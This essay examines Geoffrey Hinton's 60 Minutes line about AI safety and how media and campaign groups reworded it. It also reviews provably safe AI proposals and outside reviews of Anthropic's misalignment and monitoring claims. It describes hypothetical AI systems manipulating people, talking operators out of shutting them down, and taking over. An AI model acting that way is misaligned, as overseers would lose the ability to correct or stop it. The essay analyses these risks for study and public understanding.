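Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10–20% estimate was "not grounded on science." Huang is right that nobody has derived the figure from data. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk without predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works if the true risk is anywhere near 10%, but it isn't evidence that it is. It also leaves out what people would lose by forgoing AI, including the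 medical advances Hinton expects.

### Proposals that do promise a guarantee

In September 2023, a month before the broadcast, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *Provably safe systems*. They described their approach as "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

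Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on mathematical proof. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a short, simple program can check one. People could therefore ask a powerful AI they do not trust to write software, together with a proof that the software obeys certain rules, and run it only if the checker accepts the proof. If the checker works correctly, even a superintelligence can't get it to accept a false proof. It is hard to prove anything about neural networks, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggested using AI to work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They also proposed computer chips that run software only if it comes with a valid proof.

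*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, developed the approach into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the co-authors, as were Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
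- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might say that blood sugar must never fall below a certain level. The verifier would have to prove that the program's doses keep blood sugar from falling below that level in every situation the equations allow.

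The framework also accepts a weaker result, in which the verifier proves only that the probability of breaking the specification is below some number, such as one in a million. This might be very valuable to know, but it does not guarantee that the specification will never be broken.

Even a complete proof covers only what is in the model and the specification. If kidney disease makes a patient's body clear insulin more slowly than the equations assume, the program can give a fatal dose without violating the proof. Something similar happened with Wi-Fi, where researchers had proved that the procedure a device and a router use to agree on a secret key was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, and so read supposedly protected traffic. The proof was correct, but it did not cover how the device installed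 the key.

A Wi-Fi connection is simple compared with the world in which a superintelligence would act. A full world model would have to include human psychology, since the system could do harm by persuading people, and the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will soon have models of the physical world accurate enough for strong proofs of this kind. Supporters reply that the model need not be complete if it allows for a wide range of possibilities and the system is required to be safe in all of them. But the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, which could leave the system too restricted to be useful.

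The approach is more promising for narrow tasks, where engineers can describe the surroundings well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into developing it through a programme that Dalrymple designed. AI has also become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. That makes verification easier, but somebody still has to write a correct model and specification. No one has yet met the requirements Tegmark and Omohundro described for guaranteeing the safety of general-purpose AI.

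### How a company argues that its models are safe

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues from likelihoods and does not claim to have proved its models safe. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely," meaning that the company has probably not missed seriously harmful aims that its models hold across most situations. Another is that if the models did have such aims, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Together, the two claims imply a lower risk than either does alone. For illustration, if the chance of hidden aims of this kind were 5% and the safeguards failed in 40% of those cases, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be at most 2%.

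METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed two parts of the report, including the one on the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for that review, published as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

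The other part is about misalignment, which is closer to what worried Hinton in 2023. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, and did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will become less reassuring as models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and after seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

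## How the line has been quoted and reworded

CBS has published Hinton's answer in his own words in the CBS News transcript, more bluntly in the video caption, and more mildly in a companion article. Hogg (2023) paraphrased the safety line in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, which the business magazine Fortune published two days after the broadcast. Paolo Confino quoted the line in a Fortune profile of Hinton a year later, two days after the Nobel Prize announcement.

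| Source | Date | Wording | Difference from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, video caption | 2023, reused in 2024 | "There's no guaranteed path to safety" | Turns what Hinton can't see into a fact about the world |
| CBS News, companion article | 2023 | He "wasn't sure there was a path forward that guarantees safety for humanity" | Weaker, and adds "for humanity" |
| Hogg | 10 October 2023 | He "couldn't see a path that guarantees safety" | Accurate, but presented as his summing-up |
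| Fortune | 10 October 2024 | "I can't see a path that guarantees safety" | Exact, but without Pelley's question or "I don't know" |

### CBS's caption and article

The caption is probably true, since no technology comes with a guarantee. But CBS attributes it to Hinton, saying he "warns" of it, although he had spoken only about what he himself could see. CBS used the same caption on its page for the June 2024 repeat and a past-tense version on the CBS News archive copy. People who find the video on those pages read the reworded claim before they hear the original.

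CBS's title for the clip adds a condition that Hinton didn't. It says that AI "might take over" one day "if it isn't developed responsibly." The condition is reassuring because it implies that responsible developers could remove the danger, although Hinton had told Pelley that it wasn't clear anyone could.

The companion article's paraphrase is milder than what Hinton said. The article describes him as unsure whether a path exists, which he could be even with a promising one in view, but he told Pelley that he couldn't see any. The paraphrase does match the doubt he had expressed in May 2023, in remarks that Fortune (2023) published, about whether there was a solution, so CBS misreported the sentence without misrepresenting his opinion much. Adding "for humanity" also narrows the subject to catastrophe, whereas Pelley's question was broader.

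### Fortune's two accounts

Hogg wrote that Hinton "summed up" with the safety line, but in the broadcast Hinton said his main message was that there is enormous uncertainty about what will happen next. Although the two statements are compatible, a reader of Hogg's story would think Hinton had chosen the lack of a guarantee as his conclusion, when he was answering a question about it.

Hogg also wrote that Hinton wasn't sure "robots" could ever be stopped from wanting to take over. Hinton said "them," meaning AI systems, which don't need bodies. The change matters because people may imagine they could fight or unplug a robot, while Hinton was worried about software that talks its operators out of unplugging it. Hogg had reported that worry correctly earlier. The word "robots" probably came from the previous paragraph, where Hogg described battlefield robots as a longer-term concern, although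 Pelley had listed them among the immediate ones.

Confino's version is the most faithful of the four. He quoted the sentence exactly, along with the next one about a period of great uncertainty, and dated both to 2023. He left out "I don't know," but this barely changes the meaning because "I can't see" already limits the claim to Hinton's own knowledge.

Leaving out Pelley's question distorts the line more. Pelley set the standard at certainty by asking for a path that "ensures" safety, and Hinton answered by the same standard with "guarantees." If Pelley had asked what would make AI safer, Hinton could have answered with the experiments and regulations that Pelley listed a minute later. Without the question, Hinton seems to be demanding a guarantee unprompted, and readers who find that demand unreasonable will blame him for it.

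### A video about terrified scientists

The YouTube channel Species, which also calls itself "Documenting AGI," edited the interview much more heavily. Its nearly 16-minute video, *You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are*, had about 320,000 views after three months, according to a copy of the channel listing. The accompanying document, *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, lists the quotations with links. Two passages come from Hinton's conversation with Pelley.

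The longer passage starts with Pelley's opening question, whether humanity knows what it's doing. Hinton replies that people may soon have things more intelligent than themselves, and that in five years these "may reason better than we do." In the segment, he made the five-year remark much later, after the house-painting test, and in slightly different words. The passage then jumps to his answer about safety but skips the first three sentences, including "I don't know" and the safety line, and picks up at his claim that people normally get novel things wrong. Pelley then asks "Why not?", though he worded the question differently in the segment, and Hinton answers that AI might take over.

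The passage stops there. In the broadcast, Hinton went on to say "That's a possibility" and "I'm not saying it will happen."

The shorter passage joins Hinton's answer about manipulation and Machiavelli directly to "They might take over." In the broadcast, the two remarks are at least three minutes apart and answer different questions. An ellipsis marks the cut, but most readers would assume that only a few words are missing. Joining the remarks also makes Hinton appear to tell Pelley that AI systems would take over by manipulating people, an argument he did not make in the interview. He does seem to believe it, because in the May 2023 talk that Brown reported, he said that systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers."

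Some of the rewording is harmless, and one change makes Hinton sound more cautious than he was, since he told Pelley that AI "may well" reason better than people. The compilers linked to the CBS transcript, so anyone can check their work. But the omissions remove nearly every qualification he gave to the claim about takeover, leaving only the word "might."

The same document also contains quotations about Hinton's views that are hard to reconcile. In one, he puts the existential threat (the danger that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) at more than 50%, but a table of estimates lists his figure as 10%. Another entry attributes to Stuart Russell a remark that Hinton was tidying up his affairs and believed "we maybe have 4 years left." This remark is second-hand, shortened and taken from a social media account called AISafetyMemes, so it is much weaker evidence of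 Hinton's views than a transcript of him speaking.

### What campaigners quote instead

The safety line has not become much of a slogan. It appears word for word in CBS's transcript, in copies of that transcript such as the one Marcus annotated, and in Fortune, but these appearances are too few to call it widely quoted. Campaigners may have used it in leaflets, testimony or speeches, though several of the best-known groups use other remarks by Hinton on their websites.

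PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes Hinton on its home page, *Don't let AI companies gamble with our future*. He says that for anyone who takes the existential risk seriously, as he now does, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further." The quotation is accurate, including the "might," and comes from the May 2023 talk. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* reports that he also said of stopping, "There is no way it is going to happen," and that it was therefore "silly to sign a petition" asking for it.

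When Hinton made the remark, he thought the group's demand for a pause was sensible in principle but hopeless in practice, though a visitor to PauseAI's home page would naturally suppose that he supported it. He has since signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, as The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. That is better support for PauseAI, which makes the same demand and displays the statement at the top of the same page. Even so, Hinton told the One Decision podcast, in *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, that he saw no chance of stopping AI development and that the only hope was to make a superintelligent system benevolent.

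Yudkowsky and Soares use Hinton's estimate of more than 50% on *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Right after giving that estimate, Hinton gave his usual range of 10 to 20%, which allows for other people's opinions. The page calls the higher figure one of his "personal estimates" but does not explain the distinction. A footnote corrects his remark in the same video about how confident Yudkowsky is, but does not add his qualification.

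AISafety.info's *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* gives Hinton's higher figure and his reason for stating a lower one in a single footnote sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares could have included the same qualification without weakening their case. They write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm, so by their own reasoning 10% would be alarming enough.

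ControlAI, another group that wants a ban on superintelligence, instead quotes Hinton on timing. In its *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, he says he used to think AI would take 30 to 50 years to overtake people and now thinks "it may only be a few years." The quotation has no date, so readers can't tell when the few years began. The group's campaign page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* relies on his signature on the Statement on AI Risk.

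Campaigners probably prefer these because the safety line contains no demand, number or deadline. PauseAI wants people to stop, and Hinton's remark about stopping uses that word. A figure above 50% sounds alarming without explanation, and "a few years" gives people a reason to act now. People can also answer the safety line by saying that nothing is ever guaranteed, and a campaigner would then have to respond.

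### Hinton as an authority

People who quote any of these remarks are relying partly on who Hinton is. A page on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, does so openly. It is titled *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, and "social proof" means treating other people's belief as a reason to believe. The page lists Hinton and other well-known people who have voiced concern, with links to their statements.

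There is nothing wrong with that when the person is in a position to know, and Hinton would probably have heard of a method that guaranteed safety. His admission is also somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on the work that made him famous. He is a good witness for the modest claim that nobody knows of a way to guarantee safety.

Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, may be a better source for this point. In 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI." The quotation is on the same page as Hinton's estimate of more than 50%. Sutskever was describing the state of the research at a company trying to build such a system, so his statement covers more than what one retired scientist could see.

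Hinton's authority is much weaker support for the claim that a takeover is likely, because people with similar expertise disagree about it. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Five people are far too few to represent a field, but a 2022 survey covered 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences. In that survey, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and the rest presumably gave a lower chance. Quoting only Hinton, or only Yann LeCun, hides this disagreement.

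Temperament may also affect what an expert says he can see. In May 2023, in a story carried by Fortune, Yoshua Bengio said that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself was more optimistic. Bengio thought that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. Hinton did not say that to Pelley, but a shortened quotation can easily give the impression that he did.

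Hinton's forecasts have sometimes been wrong. A reader of Marcus's annotated transcript wrote that interviewers should ask Hinton about his 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would make them worthless within five years. This is a fair challenge to his predictions about how soon AI will surpass people, but a weaker one to the safety line, which isn't a prediction. If anything, he was wrong about radiologists because he was too confident, which he isn't when he says "I don't know."

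### Dates and qualifications

An old quote can make an expert seem more or less worried than they are now. AI Impacts, a research project that collects expert views on AI, lists a 2018 remark by Bengio that superintelligence scenarios "are not realistic." By 2023 he was putting the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, so quoting the 2018 remark as his current opinion would badly misrepresent him. Hinton's view has changed less, but he has since said that he sees two possible routes to safety, so quotations of his 60 Minutes line should include its date.

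People who quote Hinton also tend to drop his qualifications. In March 2023, half a year before Pelley's interview appeared, another CBS journalist, Brook Silva-Braga, asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the chance between "naught percent and 100 percent," and then said it was "not inconceivable." News articles repeated "not inconceivable," often without the joke or his follow-up remark that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen. He was worried that politics would require everybody to be sensible.

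One sentence is enough to quote the safety line: "Asked on *60 Minutes* in October 2023 for a path forward that ensures safety, Geoffrey Hinton said, 'I don't know. I can't see a path that guarantees safety.'" A writer who also mentions AI takeover should add that Hinton called it "a possibility" and said "I'm not saying it will happen."
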